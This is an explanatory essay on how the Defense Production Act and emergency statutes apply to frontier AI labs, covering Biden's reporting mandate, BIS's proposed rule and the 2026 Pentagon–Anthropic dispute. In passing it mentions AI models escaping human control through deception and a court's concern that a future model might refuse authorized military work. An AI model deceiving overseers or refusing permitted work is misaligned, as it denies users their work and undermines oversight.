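# The Defense Production Act, emergency powers and frontier AI labs

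## What the Defense Production Act and emergency laws allow

The Defense Production Act (DPA) is a US law that lets the president direct and finance private industry for national defense. Congress passed it in September 1950 to supply the Korean War, and presidents have since used it for missiles, vaccines and baby formula. Officials have recently directed it at frontier labs too, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. President Biden used it in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 to require reports from AI developers, and in early 2026 the Defense Department threatened to use it against Anthropic. A president who declares a national emergency gains further powers under other statutes.

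The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) explains that three of the DPA's original seven titles remain. Title I lets the government put its orders ahead of everyone else's. Title III provides money. Title VII contains the definitions, the expiry date and a power to demand information.

All three depend on the same definition of "national defense", which covers military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, emergency preparedness, and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. Congress added emergency preparedness in 1994, critical infrastructure in 2003 and homeland security in 2009. Colin Grabow of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects in *The Defense Production Act* (2026) that the widening definition has turned a mobilization law into a general tool of economic intervention. The definition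 does not include AI by name, so an order to a lab must fall under one of the listed categories, most plausibly a military program or critical infrastructure.

### Title I: priority, acceptance and allocation

Under section 101(a), as given in Justia's *2018 US Code* (2018), the president may require that contracts he deems "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" take priority over any others. A company already selling to the government would then have to fill those orders first. To assure that priority, he may also require any company he finds capable of the work to accept and perform the order, even if it would rather not sell at all. He may also allocate materials, services and facilities, with wide discretion over the method, terms and scale. Allocation is the broadest of these powers because it can decide who else gets a product. The priority power exempts contracts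 of employment, so the president cannot use it to force a company's engineers to work for the government.

For most orders, the president must find only that the order is necessary or appropriate. Section 101(b), in the official text on govinfo, requires stricter findings when the government wants to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The president must then find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without disrupting the civilian market enough to cause "appreciable hardship". The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes these findings as a condition of any use of Title I, but the statute requires them only for controls on general distribution. The president therefore would not need to find scarcity to order defense work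 from one lab, but probably would to decide which customers across the country may use a model.

The infant formula shortage of 2022 is a civilian example. President Biden's memorandum gave the Secretary of Health and Human Services authority to set nationwide priorities for formula ingredients and to allocate them, including by controlling their distribution in the civilian market.

Presidents seldom handle such orders themselves. Executive Order 13603, from 2012, divides the Title I power among cabinet secretaries by type of resource. Health and Human Services covers health resources, the Energy Department covers energy, and Commerce covers whatever isn't assigned to another department, which would include AI models and computing services. Within Commerce, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, the rulebook for priority orders. According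 to an industry guide from NDIA, the defense contractors' trade association, Commerce has let the Defense Department assign priority ratings to its own contracts for industrial resources.

First, an official (the Secretary of Defense, for military programs) determines in writing that a program promotes the national defense. An agency with rating authority then puts a delivery date and a priority rating, either DO or DX, on a contract, which makes it a rated order. A DO order takes priority over all unrated work where the delivery date requires it. A DX order, which the Pentagon's leadership reserves for programs of the highest national urgency, also takes priority over DO orders. The company has fifteen working days to accept or reject a DO order and ten for a DX order, and the rules limit its grounds for rejection. Once it accepts, it must pass the rating down to its suppliers for the parts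 and services it needs.

Rated orders are routine. Federal agencies issued more than 2.5 million rated contracts and orders between fiscal years 2018 and 2024, or roughly 350,000 a year, according to a government audit cited in *Defense Production Act Lapse*, by the law firm Haynes Boone.

A company that willfully refuses faces a fine of at most $10,000, and an individual faces the same fine, up to a year in prison, or both. Congress set that figure in 1950, and it would matter little to a large firm. A court order is the more serious threat. Under section 706, the president can ask a federal court to order compliance. If the government shows that a violation has happened or is about to happen, the statute directs the court to grant an order without requiring the government to post a bond. A company that still refused would be in contempt of court.

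Title I also has a few limits. The president may not use the DPA to control wages or prices without a joint resolution of Congress. The government cannot make a private person help with chemical or biological warfare capabilities unless the president or a cabinet-level designee personally authorizes it. The DPA has no equivalent limit for AI weapons or surveillance.

### Title III: financing production

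Title III authorizes loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies for domestic companies whose output is needed for national defense. The president must determine that certain conditions exist before using purchases or subsidies, and projects above $50 million need an act of Congress. But presidents may waive both requirements in a national emergency or to avert a severe shortfall, and the Congressional Research Service notes that they do so fairly regularly.

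The boldest recent use is the Defense Department's deal with MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company. In July 2025 the company announced that the department would buy $400 million of its preferred stock, which positioned the department to become its largest shareholder. Title III does not explicitly mention buying shares, and some members of Congress have asked for the legal basis. Other spending has been for purposes far removed from weapons. In October 2026 Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported DPA money for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, and CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* described a plan to fund gasoline and diesel refining. A lab could refuse this kind of money, but it might not want to. A government that holds a large block of a company's shares has influence that no rated order gives it.

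### Title VII: the power to demand information

Section 705 of the act (*Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code) entitles the president, by "regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", to obtain information from any person, require reports and record-keeping, inspect books, premises and property, and take sworn testimony. The demand must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", to enforcing or administering the DPA. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that this power covers studies of whether US industry can support the national defense.

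This power is broad but has some conditions. The president must issue regulations ensuring that, before any demand goes out, a competent authority has defined the scope and purpose of the inquiry and no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. A person under subpoena has the right to a lawyer. If a company ignores a subpoena, a federal district court can order it to comply and punish continued refusal as contempt. Willful violation carries the same $10,000 fine or year in prison as under Title I. A company can ask for confidential treatment of what it hands over, but this gives a lab's trade secrets only limited protection, because it ends if the president determines that withholding the information is contrary to the interest of the national defense.

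Industry surveys are the ordinary use. In November 2026 the Pentagon and BIS announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers to learn which costs and delays hold back 3D printing in defense production. Newsroom America lists the announcement under the DPA, and the survey resembles the studies described in the 2003 sentence.

### Emergency powers and the major questions doctrine

A president can use all the powers described so far, including those in Title I, without declaring an emergency. The main emergency statute does require a declaration, and the National Emergencies Act of 1976 sets the procedure. The president proclaims the emergency, names the statutes he means to use, and renews the declaration each year or lets it end. Congress can terminate the emergency by joint resolution, though the president can veto the resolution.

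The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 applies once the president declares an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad. The president can then block or regulate transactions and property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president suspend communications rules, close stations and wire facilities, or put them under government control. These powers apply in war, and those over radio also apply in other proclaimed emergencies. Export-control law, chiefly the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, does not require an emergency. It lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require licenses for sending sensitive goods, software and technology to foreign countries or foreign persons.

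IEEPA covers transactions that involve a foreign interest, so it applies much more readily to a lab selling model access to a foreign military supplier than to a dispute between the federal government and a US lab. The Communications Act covers networks and transmitters, and using it to shut down a data center would stretch the text considerably.

The Supreme Court's most relevant ruling on how far a president can stretch emergency powers is *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026. President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed sweeping tariffs under IEEPA, which lets the president "regulate" importation. The Court held, six to three, that this does not include the power to impose tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts, joined on this point by Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires the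 executive to point to clear words from Congress when it claims a power of vast economic or political consequence. They held that a verb as general as "regulate" did not meet that standard, even in an emergency. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation and thought the doctrine unnecessary. The dissenters found the text sufficient, and Justice Kavanaugh, writing for them, argued that the doctrine does not apply in foreign affairs.

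The ruling concerned IEEPA, but its reasoning bears on the DPA too. Title I expressly grants priority and allocation powers, and Congress has renewed them for decades knowing how agencies use them. A rated order for something a lab already sells to the military is therefore close to a core use of the statute. A licensing system for all large training runs, based on the word "allocate", would look far more like the tariffs. Many possible orders fall between these two examples, and there is very little case law on them. Since only three justices in the majority relied on the doctrine, nobody can be sure how it would apply in a defense procurement case.

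### How long the powers last, and the bill to change them

The DPA expires unless Congress renews it, which Congress has done at least 53 times, lately for short periods. Most of the act lapsed on September 30, 2025, until Congress revived it in November through January 30, 2026. The annual defense bill then extended it to September 30, 2026. A stopgap funding law later moved the expiry to December 11, 2026, through a clause in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). The Congressional Record (2026) shows the House taking up the package on September 1.

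Congress had not replaced that deadline by early December. Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that lawmakers expected another stopgap, lasting into February or March. On December 6, KFBK News Radio's *Congress Faces Gov't Shutdown Deadline On Dec 11th* (2026) still described the deadline as upcoming. A funding stopgap renews the DPA only if lawmakers write the clause in again.

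The 2025 lapse gives an idea of what expiry does. According to Haynes Boone, existing rated contracts stayed in force, but agencies could not issue new ones or add ratings to unrated contracts. They could arguably still place new rated orders under umbrella contracts that already carried a rating. Four sections never expire:

- the limits on wage and price controls and on chemical and biological weapons work
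- the shield that protects a company from damages when complying with a DPA order makes it break another contract
- the rules for voluntary agreements between the government and industry
- the power to review foreign investments and block them

The provisions exempt from expiry do not include the command powers of Title I or the information power. However, the information power's own wording entitles the president to use it while the act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". A lab that received a demand during a lapse could contest it, but the government could cite that phrase.

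A longer renewal, H.R. 7688 (the DPA Modernization Act of 2026), would extend the law to September 30, 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026. The bill would raise the maximum fines under Title I and the information power from $10,000 to $100,000, and generally bar DPA share purchases that leave the government with 15 percent or more of a company. It would also create a subcommittee on emerging technology that must consider AI, among other fields.

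The most consequential change in the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) is an emergency test for Title I. The Congressional Research Service reads the bill as limiting the priority power to a national emergency declared by the president, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. But the text appears to apply the test only to control of general distribution in the civilian market, because it places the test in section 101(b), next to the scarcity findings. The bill would also cap that control at one year, with a possible extension of 180 days. A rated order to a single lab for military work would need no emergency. For that kind of order, the bill deletes the words "or appropriate", so the president would have to deem the order necessary.

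The test may not restrain much even where it applies, since the president declares national emergencies on his own authority. As of August the bill had no companion in the Senate, and it expires with the current Congress on January 3, 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

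## Requiring AI labs to report to the government

Federal use of the DPA on AI began with the mildest demand, a duty to report. When President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, Congress had passed no general law on advanced AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that only the companies knew the details of their largest training runs. *The AI Executive Order*, a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that an executive order binds private companies only where the Constitution or Congress has already given the president the power. Biden used the DPA's information power, which Congress had already granted. Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google among the companies that would have to report.

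### What the order required

Section 4.2 of the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a broadly useful model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

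These companies had to report:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from attack
- who owned and held the model's weights (the trained parameters themselves), and what protected them from theft
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done in response

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was supposed to write guidance on the tests. Until it did, companies had to hand over any test results they had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. Anyone with a large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

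The order did not require anyone to run safety tests. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that the duty to report would still push companies to test, since having no tests to report would look irresponsible to the regulator. That seems plausible for a large lab with a reputation to protect. But companies also have an incentive not to test, because a company that never looks for dangerous abilities has no alarming results to report to the government.

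The order set interim thresholds for who had to report and told Commerce to update them. BIS proposed changes in September 2024.

| What triggers a report | Order, October 2023 | BIS proposal, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General model | More than 10^26 operations in training | The same |
| Model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
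| Computing cluster | 10^20 operations per second, links above 100 Gbit/s, in a single data center | More than 10^20 operations per second, links above 300 Gbit/s, no single-site condition |

The operations are the individual calculations a computer performs during training. A common rule of thumb puts the total at about 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a short piece of text. For a model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, the total is 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25, which is 60 percent of the threshold, so the developer does not have to report that run. Doubling both the parameters and the tokens quadruples the total to 2.4 × 10^26, and the developer must report.

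A company could also avoid reporting by keeping a model's training compute just below the threshold of 10^26 operations. Training a model with 800 billion parameters on the same 20 trillion tokens, for example, would take about 9.6 × 10^25 operations. The law firm Morrison Foerster expected some companies to stay just under the threshold, much as Nvidia had designed chips to fall just under an export restriction.

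The threshold was high for its time. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took 3.14 × 10^23 operations to train, about 318 times fewer than the threshold. An administration official reportedly said it was meant to cover the next generation of models but not the current one. In early 2024, no publicly known model had crossed 10^26, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, though one appeared to have crossed the biological threshold. Frontier models have since passed the general threshold.

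The cluster threshold follows from the same arithmetic. A cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second would take a million seconds, or just under twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations at full speed. At 40 percent of that speed, it would take about a month. A cluster half the size could perform the same number of operations in two months and would not have to be reported, which is why *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) notes that the threshold would miss some clusters able to train frontier models.

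The order relied on IEEPA instead to cover foreign customers of US cloud companies. Sections 4.2(c) to (e) used the national emergency over malicious cyber activity that President Obama declared in 2015. They directed Commerce to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report any foreign person training a large model with potential for malicious cyber use, and to make their foreign resellers verify customers' identities. Commerce proposed such rules in January 2024. IEEPA would not have covered most US labs' own training runs, because they involve no foreign interest.

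### The first reports and the proposed rule

BIS sent a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, said the reason was that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). The companies had agreed on categories of safety tests but had no common standard to meet, so officials would have struggled to compare results across labs.

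In September BIS proposed to turn this one-time survey, which it now called a pilot, into a permanent reporting requirement. Its notice, available on govinfo, sets out a quarterly cycle. By April 15, for example, a company would email BIS about any training run or cluster above the thresholds that was planned for before October 15. BIS would reply with detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an answer. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have to confirm this for seven more quarters. Companies that failed to file could face a compulsory demand or prosecution, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq.

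BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies, all of them large, were above the thresholds, and that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year in total. The questions had to cover the order's three subjects, plus other information about a model's safety and reliability, or about "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security". This fourth subject would have let BIS ask about nearly anything a lab does. BIS listed it among the order's own requirements, but section 4.2 doesn't contain it.

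The notice also gave a different reason for the reports. Buchanan had spoken of protecting the public, whereas BIS wrote mainly about military suppliers. Makers of aircraft, sensors and security software were starting to build AI models into their products, it argued, so the government needed to know:

- how many US companies could produce such models
- whether the models were reliable enough for uses where an accident could kill someone
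- whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them
- what enemies might do with similar models, so that the defense industry could prepare

BIS said the answers would help it decide whether to stimulate development or invest in defenses. The rule itself would not have restricted anything, but Dorsey (2024), another law firm, warned clients that the information could lead to further regulation of AI activity across borders.

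### What industry and safety groups told BIS

The main trade associations accepted the idea of reporting but objected to the frequency and method. In its *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024), CCIA, an association of computer and internet companies, asked for reports once or twice a year and 60 days to answer questions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted annual reports. Both thought BIS had underestimated the work. BIS's estimate works out to about 333 hours a year for each of 15 companies, and the Chamber pointed out that a single report would need staff from computing infrastructure, model development, red-teaming, sales forecasting and legal teams.

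Their complaint about security seems stronger. BIS called the information extremely sensitive but proposed to start the process by email. SIIA's *Response to RIN 0694 AJ55* (2024), from a software industry association, warned that encrypting an attachment and emailing the password separately does little good once an attacker can read the inbox. It asked for an isolated system with tight access controls. A file describing how each frontier lab protects its weights would be useful to anyone planning to steal them, so a badly run reporting system could create the danger it is supposed to reduce. The trade groups also wanted the rule to exempt the reports from public-records requests.

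SIIA's comments suggest that BIS's January survey covered benchmark scores, the conditions for a "pause" in development or deployment, and the role of outside evaluators. SIIA wanted room for longer explanations. It said outside evaluators are usually in no position to decide whether a model is fit for release, and that companies more often ask whether the right safeguards are in place than whether to pause.

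AI safety groups supported the rule and mostly wanted it expanded. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, agreed in its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* that the costs were minimal compared with the cost of building large models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, asked in its *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024) for extra reports whenever something significant and unexpected happened. Without them, a lab on a quarterly schedule could discover a dangerous ability in late April and not have to report it until July. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*, asked for reporting to be adjusted for open-source models so that the burden wouldn't stifle them.

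BIS never issued a final rule. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal the order, as *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) records, and President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025. A second order three days later, reproduced on CustomsMobile, directed agencies to review everything they had done under the revoked order and to suspend, revise or rescind any actions that conflicted with the new policy.

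The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but left the legal power in place. BIS had relied on the DPA and on the delegation in Executive Order 13603, neither of which depends on Biden's order. A later president could therefore restart the reporting requirement without a new law.

### Does the information power reach this far?

Critics of the order objected to using the DPA to make a few companies report permanently on commercial products and safety tests, not to the industry surveys BIS had conducted under the same power for years. Mehra (2025) makes the fullest case against this use of the DPA in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University.

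Mehra accepts that the statute's wording is broad. But the president may demand only what is necessary or appropriate to administer the DPA, and Mehra takes the act's purpose to be the supply of critical goods for national defense. Mehra argues that the order instead addressed ethical development, labels for AI-generated content, fraud, bias and lost jobs. However, the passages Mehra quotes come from the order's opening statements of purpose and principle, which introduce a very long document with many unrelated parts. Section 4.2 has its own stated purpose, the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defense and critical infrastructure. The BIS notice connects each kind of report to a military need.

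This reply works better for some reports than for others. The Pentagon has an obvious interest in whether a model it depends on is secure and reliable. A lab's tests of whether its chatbot could help an amateur make a pathogen have less to do with military supply than with homeland security or critical infrastructure. The definition of national defense covers both, but BIS quoted it without the sentence on protecting critical infrastructure. The Center for AI Policy rightly asked BIS to include critical infrastructure in the background section, because that part of the definition is the most natural basis for asking about cyberattacks.

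A second objection, made by Mehra, is that presidents have used the DPA for tangible goods in short supply, such as minerals or ventilators, and AI is hardly scarce when the market took in more than $214 billion in the year after the order. This is a fair objection to orders to produce or allocate goods. It is much weaker against a demand for information, because the information power has no scarcity test and a government may reasonably want to find a weakness before it becomes a shortage. Ordinary BIS surveys already cover research spending, technical capabilities and competitive outlook, though they don't usually cover the results of bioweapons tests. The fourth category, "other information", is more vulnerable in court. The statute requires officials to define the scope of an inquiry before they demand answers, and a court might find that such an open-ended category hardly does so.

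Republican lawmakers and their allies objected more broadly. In January 2024, days before the first deadlines, AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024) described a campaign by tech lobbyists, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists against the reporting mandate. By March a House Oversight subcommittee was examining the order, and The Washington Times (2024) reported that the committee was divided over whether it was an illegal abuse of power. In a hearing record of the U.S. House of Representatives, one critic asked, "What does this have to do with defense production?" The critic argued that the DPA is for war or emergency, that the country was not at war, and that AI would not go away like a temporary crisis.

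This is legally the weakest of the objections. The DPA requires no war or declared emergency for information demands, and its statement of policy mentions meeting defense needs in peacetime. The objection has more force as a complaint about Congress's role, because lawmakers wrote the act with mobilization in mind and would normally create a permanent reporting system for a new technology themselves. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* recommends that Congress consider targeted reforms before renewing such broad powers. Grabow criticizes the act's growth under presidents of both parties, but is mainly concerned with subsidies.

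The last dispute is about the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress. Mehra thinks a court could apply it here because compliance might be expensive and delay products, and because state legislatures were debating hundreds of AI bills while Congress had yet to settle the issue. Mehra gives no dollar figure for the cost. Even if the reports took 50,000 hours a year, ten times BIS's estimate, the whole industry would pay $15 million at $300 an hour, which is very little for companies that spend billions on computing. The statute also names the power expressly, in words like "require such reports". To apply the doctrine, a court would have to treat the political importance of AI as decisive on its own.

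The doctrine would matter far more if the government required labs to get permission before releasing a model, rather than only to file reports. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that even if the information power covers reports on large training runs, it would not necessarily let the government restrict a model's release, and that broad regulation of what models can do would need an act of Congress. Under Biden's order, an official who read an alarming test result could have asked more questions or warned other agencies, but the reporting power would not have let that official stop the launch.

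Mehra argues that an order requiring AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries would probably survive in court, because judges defer to presidents on national security. The order would have to identify a specific threat, show a concrete link to defense capabilities and tie its measures to tangible defense needs. Mehra even suggests requiring developers to train their models to counter hostile uses of AI, a much heavier demand than anything in section 4.2. The objection is therefore mostly to Biden's reasons and the breadth of the questions, and a narrower order with a better explanation could require much of the same information.

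According to a 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, Biden's order makes it harder for a lab to argue that the DPA doesn't reach AI at all, but it doesn't make every demand lawful. The first point rests only on past practice, because no court ruled on the mandate. The labs had little reason to sue. Many had already promised voluntary disclosures, the trade groups didn't dispute BIS's authority in their comments, and the order was revoked before there was a final rule to challenge.

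### What the reports achieved

The government compelled answers to at least one survey, but people outside government can say little about how useful they were. The answers are confidential under the DPA, BIS published no findings from them, and no publicly known decision on an investment, a contract or a safeguard was based on them. The order's effect on companies' testing is equally uncertain, since several labs had started such tests before it was issued.

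Since then the executive branch has moved toward voluntary cooperation, most recently with Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026. Congress has shown little sign of removing the information power, and H.R. 7688, the pending renewal bill, would keep it. The one new limit that the Congressional Research Service describes would stop the president from using the power to collect sensitive personal information. It would not protect a lab's training plans or test results.

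## Ordering a lab to supply a model or to hold one back

The Biden mandate required labs only to provide information. In February 2026 the Trump administration went much further, threatening to use Title I of the DPA to get Anthropic's model Claude on terms the company had refused. By June officials were also keeping new Anthropic and OpenAI models from the public.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

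US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, while discussing a wider rollout with Anthropic, the department asked for a clause letting it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

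On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the department would label the company a supply-chain risk and shut it out of military work, or might use the DPA to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

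There is no public record of a DPA order. The nearest equivalent was Hegseth's announcement that Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to six months. Trump had threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that time. Neither man named a law that would require the company to keep serving the department.

The department issued the formal label under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. The first, section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, covers the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, in California, held that the statute targets covert acts, whereas Anthropic had argued openly about contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had given it no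 chance to respond before applying the label.

The second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld that label 2–1 on September 25. Judge Katsas wrote for the majority that the act covers the risk of any person manipulating a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that a later version of Claude would refuse authorized work, because Anthropic shapes each new version through training. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought the act required deliberate subversion and deceit. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between meeting the Secretary's demands and receiving a national-security label.

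The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

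### Who should decide how the military uses a model

Hegseth held that the law and the elected commander-in-chief set the limits on military force, and that no supplier should have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Anthropic, said its leaders had told him the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the restrictions. No commander would want to depend on that in battle. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation, reportedly the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but the government's lawyer warned in court of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

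Amodei agreed that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. He objected to autonomous weapons because Anthropic's testing had convinced it that Claude was not yet reliable enough to use in them safely, and a mistake could kill people. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law protects Americans less than it seems to. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

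Anthropic is well placed to make the argument about weapons, since a manufacturer knows how its product fails. The surveillance argument is about what the law ought to be, and Anthropic has no special authority on that, but a company doesn't need such authority to decline a sale. The Pentagon's worries are a good reason to buy from someone else, which Judge Lin agreed it was free to do, but a weaker reason to force Anthropic to sell.

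### Three demands under Title I

The day after Hegseth's ultimatum, Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, examined what Title I would allow. Rozenshtein, a law professor who later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, still concedes a good deal to the government. The analysis depends on exactly what the government demands.

Priority access is the easiest demand to defend. The government would get a product Anthropic already sells ahead of other customers, as it regularly does with software suppliers. But this would not have settled the dispute, because Anthropic was willing to sell Claude and the Pentagon wanted different terms.

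Whether the government could demand the same model without usage restrictions is a much closer question. The government would argue that the product stays the same because only the contract changes, not the model's weights or abilities. Anthropic would reply that the restrictions are part of its service and that it offers nobody an unrestricted Claude. Facts that later came out in court help the government. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has a usage policy that is purely contractual. Judge Lin found that Anthropic could not enforce it technically and could not see the military's prompts. Removing the two restrictions from the contract would therefore not change the software.

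A company might be able to reject a rated order like this if it doesn't normally supply the item or if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale. But the Commerce Department can direct the company to accept the order anyway. The government could also use the allocation power, which lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of that language arguably favors the government. There is little past practice to go on, because presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, according to James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's appeals court whom Rozenshtein cites.

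Forced retraining would be the hardest to justify. Some of Claude's restraint comes from its training, and a Claude retrained to remove that restraint looks much more like a new product. Federal emergency officials have taken the view that the government can use the DPA to make companies produce things they don't ordinarily make. Baker responds that Congress should have stated such a power clearly, and didn't. The government could point to the DPA's definition of "services", which includes the development of a critical technology item, but a court applying the major questions doctrine might well want clearer language.

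The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one case, a magistrate judge in New York refused, concluding that Congress had chosen not to grant that authority. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a general procedural law. The DPA expressly lets the government compel companies, so the Pentagon would have a stronger legal argument. But the ruling suggests that judges hesitate to make a company build something at odds with its own product.

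Retraining would also raise a First Amendment question. If training decisions are a form of expression, the order would make Anthropic express values it rejects. *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed in support of Anthropic by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and others, argues that the First Amendment protects the company's design choices. The Supreme Court accepted in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that some algorithmic curation is protected speech, but several justices questioned how far the principle goes. The two Anthropic rulings don't resolve this, since on free speech they mainly addressed whether the government had punished the company for its public statements.

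It is unclear which demand Hegseth had in mind. The court record describes an order to provide Claude without the restrictions, but a senior official told Axios that the aim was to make Anthropic adapt the model itself, without any safeguards (Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*). A real order would have had to specify one of these demands, and Anthropic's chances in court would have depended heavily on which one.

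Forcing a lab to supply a model also has a practical weakness that no court ruling would fix. AI models go out of date quickly, and the D.C. Circuit accepted that the military can't keep using old ones. Under a DPA order, every replacement would come from the same unwilling company. If the Pentagon fears that Anthropic will build its objections into a future Claude, forcing the company to supply that model makes the problem worse. The department and its contractors test each model before using it, but a resentful supplier might have reason to hide the faults they are looking for.

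Rozenshtein expected a lab that received an order to comply under protest, because refusal can be a crime, and immediately ask a court to block the order. Hegseth might not have needed to win such a case if the threat of an order had changed Anthropic's behavior, but it did not. Other labs had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms, including Elon Musk's xAI for classified work.

### A risk to national security, or essential to it

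Hegseth's threat to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk implied that its product was too dangerous to use, but his threat of a DPA order implied that it was too important to do without. Before the February meeting, a defense official had told Axios that "we need them and we need them now".

A government can value a product and distrust the people who make it, so the two ideas are not strictly contradictory. But Hegseth offered them as alternative penalties for the same refusal, which makes them look more like leverage than a judgment about risk. Judge Lin treated the DPA threat as evidence that the government didn't really fear sabotage. She also cited the government's later talks with Anthropic about using its new model, Mythos, and an email Michael sent the day after the label became formal, in which he told Anthropic "we are very close here" on a contract. An official who threatens a DPA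 order therefore creates evidence against a later claim that the company is a danger.

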